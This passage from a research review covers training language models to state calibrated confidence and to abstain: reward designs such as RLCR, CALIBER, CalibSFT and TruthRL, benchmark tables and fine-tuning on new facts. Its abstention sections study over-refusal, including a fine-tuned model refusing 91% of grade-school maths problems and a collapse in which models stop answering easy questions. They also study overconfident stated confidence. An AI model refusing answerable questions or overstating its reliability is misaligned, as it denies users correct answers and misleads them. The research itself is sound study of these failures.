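Many rewards satisfy the conditions, and they penalise errors in confidence differently. Under RLCR, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right loses 0.04 of expected reward whether it states 90% or 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues also tested a hybrid reward in which a right answer given with confidence $c$ earns $c$ and a wrong one earns $c + \ln(1-c)$. Under that reward, stating 90% lowers expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, so a model that can't estimate its chances precisely does better by erring on the low side. Other rewards in their range favour erring on the high side. RLVR is at that extreme and doesn't penalise overconfidence at all.

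They trained models of two to four billion parameters from three families, and the results mostly followed this order. Models trained with rewards near the overconfident end stated higher confidence relative to their accuracy. The exception was on DeepMath, where Qwen3-4B often failed to produce a valid response.

Such a reward could suit uses where overconfidence is especially harmful, but it can have side effects. Qwen2.5 answered 53.1% of easy DeepMath problems correctly with RLVR but only 33.1% with the hybrid, even though the hybrid satisfies every condition for honest effort. Those conditions describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

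### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model produced 32 responses to each question, and training raised the probability of those with above-average rewards.

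They compared RLCR with RLVR and with a more expensive alternative, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. They tested on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six datasets from outside the training task:

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other six: accuracy | Other six: ECE | Other six: AUROC |
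|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it was still better calibrated than RLVR, but its error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The average also hides large differences between the datasets, which include GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts:

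| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | Classifier ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

On CommonsenseQA, only 9% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of RLCR's error, and the rest must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, only 12% of the answers were right, so most of the error must come from overconfidence. RLCR did best on TriviaQA, where it was about as accurate as on HotpotQA. The model evidently adjusted its confidence too little when questions were much easier or harder than its training questions.

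Much of RLCR's improvement over RLVR on these six datasets comes from no longer stating nearly 100% confidence. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 50% would have an average ECE of 0.23, almost as good as RLCR's 0.21. But its AUROC would be only 0.50, so the RLCR model did learn something about its errors that carried over to new subjects.

RLCR's confidence was also less coherent on unfamiliar questions. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets.

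The written analysis improves calibration, but the reward matters more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets. The RLVR model, prompted to write the same kind of analysis, still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the others.

RLCR's advantage over a separate classifier was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 Big-Math problems, both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, and the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On other subjects, RLCR had a lower ECE (0.25 against 0.33). RLCR also takes less compute to run because it needs only one model.

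### The cost in accuracy

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's accuracy was within two points of RLVR's on the training tasks, but other researchers have sometimes found larger losses. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on Big-Math with each method. On mathematics, RLCR was less accurate than RLVR by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for an 8B Llama model. The Llama model was still poorly calibrated after RLCR, with an ECE of 0.29 on mathematics and 0.28 on other subjects.

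The form of the reward may be partly responsible. With confidence $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the difference is $2q$. If the model states 5% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.1 more than a wrong one, whereas in RLVR it always earns 1 more. A model that correctly states low confidence on hard problems therefore has little incentive to learn to solve them.

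*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools such as web search, raises a related concern about RLCR. The lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one, which may make training sensitive to the mix of questions. The paper's alternative gives a right answer at least 1, even at 0% confidence, and a wrong answer at most 0.

Lee and Lee tried a different change, in which the model also states a confidence $r$ in its reasoning. Their reward subtracts a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ when the answer is right and a multiple of $r^2$ when it is wrong. For the Llama model, this change recovered 4.6 of the 7.4 accuracy points lost and lowered the ECE on other subjects from 0.28 to 0.19.

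However, the extra terms stop the reward from being a proper scoring rule for $q$. If both multiples are 1, for example, the confidence that maximizes expected reward for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is 40%. Some of the improvement on unfamiliar questions may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that training accuracy and confidence together can't correct overconfidence without noticeably reducing accuracy. Its method, DCPO, keeps the two objectives separate. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found no such drop when they trained Qwen3-8B with several methods. The model's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 64.2% with RLVR, 64.7% with DCPO and 65.3%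 with RLCR.

Separating the objectives also doesn't guarantee better confidence estimates. Damani and colleagues applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and stated confidence of their finished RLVR model. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, about the same as with RLCR, but the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Whether joint training lowers accuracy therefore seems to depend on the model and the training details.

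### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence only after it has answered. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue that this single number has to reflect both how hard the question is for the model and whether this particular answer is right. Their method has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering.

Each confidence has its own target. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward is the usual reward for a right answer plus a squared-error score for each confidence.

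Training everything at once soon collapsed the model's first confidence to a handful of values. The target for this confidence is the same in every attempt at a problem, so its score varied little between attempts and the other rewards outweighed it. Finlay and colleagues therefore began by training only the first confidence, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

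They trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers and scored the second confidence. The table gives the ECE:

| Test set | 7B: RLVR | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: RLVR | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (not in training) | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (not in training) | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
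| SimpleQA (not in training) | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had a lower error than RLCR in every case, but it was 0.9 to 1.6 points less accurate than RLVR on Big-Math. The results on unfamiliar subjects are more convincing because Finlay and colleagues used the Big-Math test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

Calibration error remained large on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. The larger model's ECE was 0.399, so its stated confidence still averaged about 45%.

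CALIBER made the smaller model better at identifying its errors on some benchmarks but not others. Its AUROC was higher than RLCR's on Big-Math (0.806 against 0.753) and SimpleQA (0.669 against 0.655), but slightly lower on GPQA (0.585 against 0.601) and TriviaQA (0.809 against 0.814). The larger model's AUROC improved from 0.618 to 0.731 on GPQA and from 0.808 to 0.857 on TriviaQA. But a simpler method, which trained only the final confidence to match the share of successful attempts, scored slightly higher on both (0.733 and 0.868).

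Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether the way they were matched mattered. On Big-Math, the swapped version of the smaller model was about as well calibrated as CALIBER, with an ECE of 0.024. On all three unfamiliar datasets, swapping worsened both models' calibration. For example, it raised the larger model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.111 to 0.256. The larger model's result is harder to interpret because the swapped version's first stage apparently lasted 400 steps instead of 100.

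Comparing the two confidences also shows how much the model's reasoning informs its confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by 5.0 percentage points on average when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small, so most of its final confidence was present before it started to reason.

### Confidence bunched on a few numbers

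Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong.

This slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the confidence $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $\bar u$ the average reward over all the values it might state. The learning signal for $c_i$ is then

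$$\pi_i (u_i - \bar u)$$

Suppose a model's answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model almost always states 95% confidence but states 40% once in a thousand responses. Stating 40% earns a much better reward, but the learning signal is only 0.0003. If the model stated 40% a quarter of the time, the signal would be nearly 200 times as strong.

When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, it continued to use only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This may help explain why Damani and colleagues reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the same model.

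Their solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and mark them right or wrong.
2. Set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of right responses to that question and its own result (1 or 0).
3. Choose equal numbers of responses for every target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
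4. Fine-tune the model on the target confidence for all the chosen responses, but on the reasoning and answer only for the right ones.

For example, if 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones have a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, the model's success rate on that question. Training on wrong responses teaches the model to state low confidence, and step 4 prevents it from learning the mistakes in those responses.

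Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight benchmarks in other areas. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 elsewhere. Accuracy improved by almost two points on both sets of benchmarks. Four other reinforcement learning methods also became better calibrated when they started from CalibSFT, so the benefit doesn't depend on RLCR's particular reward.

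Bunching can't be the whole problem. Without CalibSFT, RLCR still raised the average AUROC in mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82, so the model's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones better, despite the few values it used. Even with CalibSFT, the model's calibration error was twice as large outside mathematics as within it.

CalibSFT also needs the reinforcement learning that follows it. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone lowered the ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

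### Rewards from the spread of sampled answers

A single right or wrong mark is a noisy guide to confidence, since an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still marked wrong 30% of the time. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaced this mark with a smoother target based on how much the model's answers vary.

They sampled several answers to each question and used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure how similar the answers were. From the table of similarities between every pair of answers, they computed the *von Neumann entropy*:

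$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table, scaled to add up to one. If ten answers all mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0. If the ten have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and the entropy is 2.3.

Platt scaling on labelled questions then turned the entropy into a probability $u^*$ that the answer was wrong. Finally, they trained the model to reason about a fixed answer and state its own estimate $u$, with the reward

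$$1 - \max(0.05, |u - u^*|)$$

Scoring the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the target works here because the target is already a probability, so the model does best by matching it to within 0.05. If the target were simply right or wrong, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn the most at 100% confidence. The training can't affect the answers because it changes only a small set of added weights that the developer switches on after the model has answered.

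Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and compared the entropy reward with one based only on the Brier score. On new questions from the same datasets, the ECE was 0.072 with the entropy reward and 0.157 with the Brier reward. On GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data, the ECE was 0.032 with the entropy reward and 0.333 with the Brier reward. The two trained models separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on GSM8K, with AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.669, so the entropy reward's advantage there was entirely in the level of confidence.

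An ECE of 0.032 on an unfamiliar task is much lower than RLCR or CALIBER achieved on most such tasks, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The model's average confidence may have matched its accuracy on GSM8K by chance, as RLVR's near-constant confidence did on CommonsenseQA. Like other measures of output consistency, the entropy also can't detect systematic errors.

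## Training models to decline to answer

A model that can estimate its chance of being right can use that estimate to decide whether to answer. *Abstention*, such as replying "I don't know", makes sense only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, so the decision depends on how much worse it is.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

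$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)p - L$$

Answering beats abstaining only when this is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L = 3$, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues note that a scorer can set the same 75% threshold by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer.

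A developer can apply the threshold outside the model to any calibrated confidence. RLCR suits this because its reward in effect averages such scores over every threshold, as He, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. An overconfident model would answer too often. If only 60% of its answers at 90% confidence are right, those answers lose an average of 0.6 points each when $L = 3$. Alternatively, the developer can train the model itself to decide whether to answer.

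### Fine-tuning on refusals

The earliest approach was SFT on examples of refusal. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge, since a lucky guess passes. But over many similar questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, about 70% of the examples end in "I am sure", so the model learns to give "sure" a probability of about 70%. If it then writes whichever word is more likely, its threshold for writing "sure" is 50%, however harmful a wrong answer would be.

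Zhang and colleagues trained models on half the subjects in a dataset and tested them on the other half. They ranked the answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is higher when right answers come first. On unfamiliar MMLU subjects, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. On another dataset, ParaRel, R-Tuning helped the same model (77.3 against 64.1) but hurt the 7-billion-parameter version (74.6 against 78.1).

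Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a stricter version. They sampled 256 answers to each question in CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used "I don't know" as the target only when all 256 were wrong. After fine-tuning, the model solved 2.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, down from 83.0%, and refused to answer 91.3%.

Refusal training was only one cause of this apparent extreme over-refusal. Ordinary SFT on the same questions, without any refusals, also cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%, and the model answered the rest incorrectly. Training on short factual answers had evidently damaged the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, so many of the refusals may have replaced wrong answers.

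### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward a right answer more than abstaining, and abstaining more than a wrong answer. TruthRL uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1 respectively, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. It trains with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model responds to each question several times and training favours the responses with above-average rewards. If one response is wrong and another is "I don't know", training favours "I don't know" over the wrong answer, which RLVR does not do.

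Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average shares of right and wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining responses were abstentions.

| Model | Before training: right, wrong | Accuracy-only reward: right, wrong | TruthRL: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7%, 61.4% | 28.6%, 70.6% | 18.6%, 12.9% |
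| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1%, 53.1% | 36.7%, 63.3% | 31.0%, 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with documents | 38.6%, 46.5% | 47.9%, 50.1% | 37.6%, 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 37.7%, 54.1% | 52.2%, 47.7% | 44.4%, 18.8% |

The accuracy-only model shows roughly what each model could have answered if it had always tried. Compared with that model, TruthRL produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer right answers and 29 to 58 points fewer wrong ones. Only about 12% to 22% of the withheld answers would have been right, so withholding them was worthwhile at a 50% threshold. The loss of right answers was greater on difficult questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, Qwen without documents answered 3.6% of questions correctly with TruthRL and 13.2% with the accuracy-only reward.

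Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents. When they raised it from 0 to 0.5, which moves the threshold from 50% to 75%, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. Most of the extra refusals therefore replaced right answers. They conclude that 0 is the best reward, but they judged the models by a score that also gives abstaining 0 points. If the score gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2.

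Small changes in the reward for abstaining can have very different effects on different models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions. As this reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. At 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same training failed on open-ended questions because the starting models said "I don't know" too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward it.

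*KARL* (2026) notes that explicit rewards for abstention can still make models refuse too often and lose accuracy. Some newer methods adjust training to the question. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts it to the question's difficulty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use web search, bases the reward for abstaining on the model's estimated chance of answering the question correctly, and lowers the reward if the model starts to refuse too often.

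### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty for errors can make a model refuse even questions it can answer. Let $a$ be the probability that the model attempts a question and $q$ the chance that its attempt is right. The expected score is $a[(1+L)q - L]$, and the training signal for the log odds of answering is

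$$a(1-a)\,[(1+L)q - L]$$

The signal correctly favours answering when $q$ is above the threshold, but it weakens as $a$ shrinks, and at $a = 0.001$ it is about 250 times weaker than at $a = 0.5$. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model should pull the model back towards answering, but that pull contains the same factor $a(1-a)$, so it weakens too.

This matters mainly because the same parameters affect $a$ for every question. If most training questions are too hard, training lowers the probability of answering in general, including on easy questions. Once that probability is low, the training signal from easy questions that could raise it again has almost disappeared.

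Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions left out of training fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01, and it stayed low for 8,000 steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The same thing happened in all three runs. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the hard questions had caused the collapse.

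A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000. A developer could easily miss such a collapse because the average reward rises from a negative number to zero as the model stops answering.

These experiments show that collapse is possible, but not how common it is. They gave the model a fixed choice between answering and refusing at the first token, and didn't test refusals in ordinary prose. Before Wei and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B also lost points on CRAG when given no documents, but after TruthRL it still answered about a third of the questions.

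Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training, with a separate confidence estimate, and applying the confidence threshold only once the model is in use. This method resembles RLCR but gives a right answer twice as much weight as the Brier score. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, 98% of answers passed the threshold, and accuracy was 94%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not apply to verbalised confidence.

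### Following a threshold stated in the prompt

Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to use one confidence threshold for answering, but someone looking for ideas may want more guesses than someone checking a drug dose. A single model could suit both users if it adjusted to a threshold stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt to train such a model failed because it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was.

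He and colleagues trace the failure to the way GRPO usually adjusts rewards, dividing each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four abstain. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1, and the larger penalty has no effect. Che and colleagues show that when a model rarely answers, this moves the threshold to 50% for every penalty.

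Leaving out the division restores the difference, but the largest penalties then dominate training. For a requested threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. He and colleagues' method, RLEC, therefore multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. The expected reward for answering becomes

$$(1-t)^{b-1}(p - t)$$

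This is still positive exactly when $p > t$, so the scaling doesn't change the right decision.

Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics problems and HotpotQA and tested on eight benchmarks. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the request, but its answers still fell short of 90% accuracy when that was requested.

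The shortfall was largest on questions that test recall of obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 points when trained with RLVR. The RLEC model was still penalized less for wrong answers because it abstained more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

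RLEC also doesn't seem much better than RLCR at choosing which questions to answer. When the 30-billion-parameter models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. RLEC's advantage was finer control, because the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points.

### Stating the penalty in a test

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, and they tested whether this would reward a method that reduces errors. They ran four models that were at the frontier in late 2025 on all of SimpleQA. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

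The table compares results with and without the check. In the last column, each question included a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a format that Kalai and colleagues call an *open rubric*.

| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score with open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
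| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it would still lower all four models' scores on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Under the open rubric, the check raised every score.

Penalising errors is enough to produce this reversal, even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the original answers, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the check, because they could abstain more. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

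The check also helped slightly when the rubric had no penalty. In that case, the question included an instruction to guess, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of two answers, which means the result isn't evidence for abstention.

Telling a model to guess also shows directly how many correct answers it loses by abstaining. With no rubric, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly. When told in the question that there was no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5%. Right answers rose to 21.8%, but wrong ones rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had lost few correct answers by abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 had lost more, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was free to guess.

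Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the models had been told to answer only if they were more than 75% confident. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A model that follows open rubrics well may still have to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

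### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises every wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original set of 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools and are told to abstain unless they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

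The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

This formula excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, rather than the share of all answers that are wrong.

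When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with a score of 67 and the highest accuracy, at 79%.

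Those two numbers imply a high hallucination rate. If 79% of responses were right and the score was 67, about 12% were wrong. The model didn't give the right answer on 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. A model that got 20% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of only 30% would be wrong on 30% of the remaining 80%, or 24% of all questions, twice as many as Claude Fable 5.2. An answer from Claude Fable 5.2 has about a 13% chance of being wrong, compared with 55% for the other model.

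Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current list, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A model can get a low rate by abstaining on almost everything, so the rate is hard to interpret without also knowing the model's accuracy.

Differences between versions of the same model can be equally misleading. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. But accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose by the same amount, from 22.0% to 23.8%, so the newer model's score didn't change.

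A model can also reduce its hallucination rate without losing accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. AA-Omniscience also counts towards the company's main ranking of models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so developers who want to rank highly now have some reason to train for abstention.

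## Fine-tuning to correct factual errors

A model that abstains avoids stating a false fact, but the user still doesn't get the correct one. Developers have tried to make models answer correctly by fine-tuning them on correct answers, rewarding more accurate answers, and editing the weights that seem to store a particular fact.

### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

The obvious way to correct a model's factual errors is to fine-tune it on the right answers to questions it gets wrong. Many of those questions will concern facts that the model never learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) tested how learning such facts affects a model's other answers.

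They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. With each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

- **Highly known** (24%): the top answer was right with all ten sets.
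- **Maybe known** (23%): the top answer was right with some sets but not others.
- **Weakly known** (17%): the top answer was always wrong, but at least one random sample was right.
- **Unknown** (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets of equal size with different shares of facts that were new to the model. The test questions covered facts that weren't in any of these datasets, so a fall in accuracy meant that the model had become worse at using what it had learned before fine-tuning.

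The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to then, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything, and its test accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the data contained. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

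$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8%. Learning unknown facts, such as where obscure places are, also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that weren't in the training data, including who founded a company, though the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there (−3.0).

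Training on one group at a time made the difference clearer. Each cell gives accuracy at the peak and after 50 passes:

| Facts used in training | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

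The model trained for longest on unknown facts gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had known best. Training on maybe-known facts worked best overall, mainly because it improved accuracy on other maybe-known facts (69.9%, against 60.1% after training on highly known ones). SFT therefore suits errors where the model has the fact but doesn't reliably produce it. Developers can find these errors by sampling several answers to the same question. They may still need to limit the model's confidence, since training on known facts tends to make models overconfident.

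Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the right answer with "I don't know" for facts the model didn't know. This prevented the drop in accuracy on the questions the model answered, but the model then declined to answer more than 40% of questions.

These results come from a single model, but Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, confirmed the main finding using invented people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They first taught some of these facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B through further pretraining, so they knew which facts were new to it. They then fine-tuned it on unknown facts for one attribute and known facts for the other three. Accuracy on known facts about the first attribute fell by more than half, and accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell. Their standard training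 made only three passes through the data, so keeping training short isn't enough to prevent these losses.

Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of unknown facts matters less than whether known facts of the same kind accompany them. When they replaced a small share of the facts about one attribute with unknown ones, accuracy fell only slightly if they kept the remaining facts, but sharply if they deleted them. Deleting known facts also removes useful training examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by the unknown ones. It still suggests mixing corrections with facts of the same kind that the model already knows.

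The old facts may still be in the model after fine-tuning, although *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes the damage as forgetting. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the name in the question, meaning it drew less on the name when producing the answer. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored this attention and much of the lost accuracy. The test facts weren't among those added, so the model had probably kept them but lost access to them.

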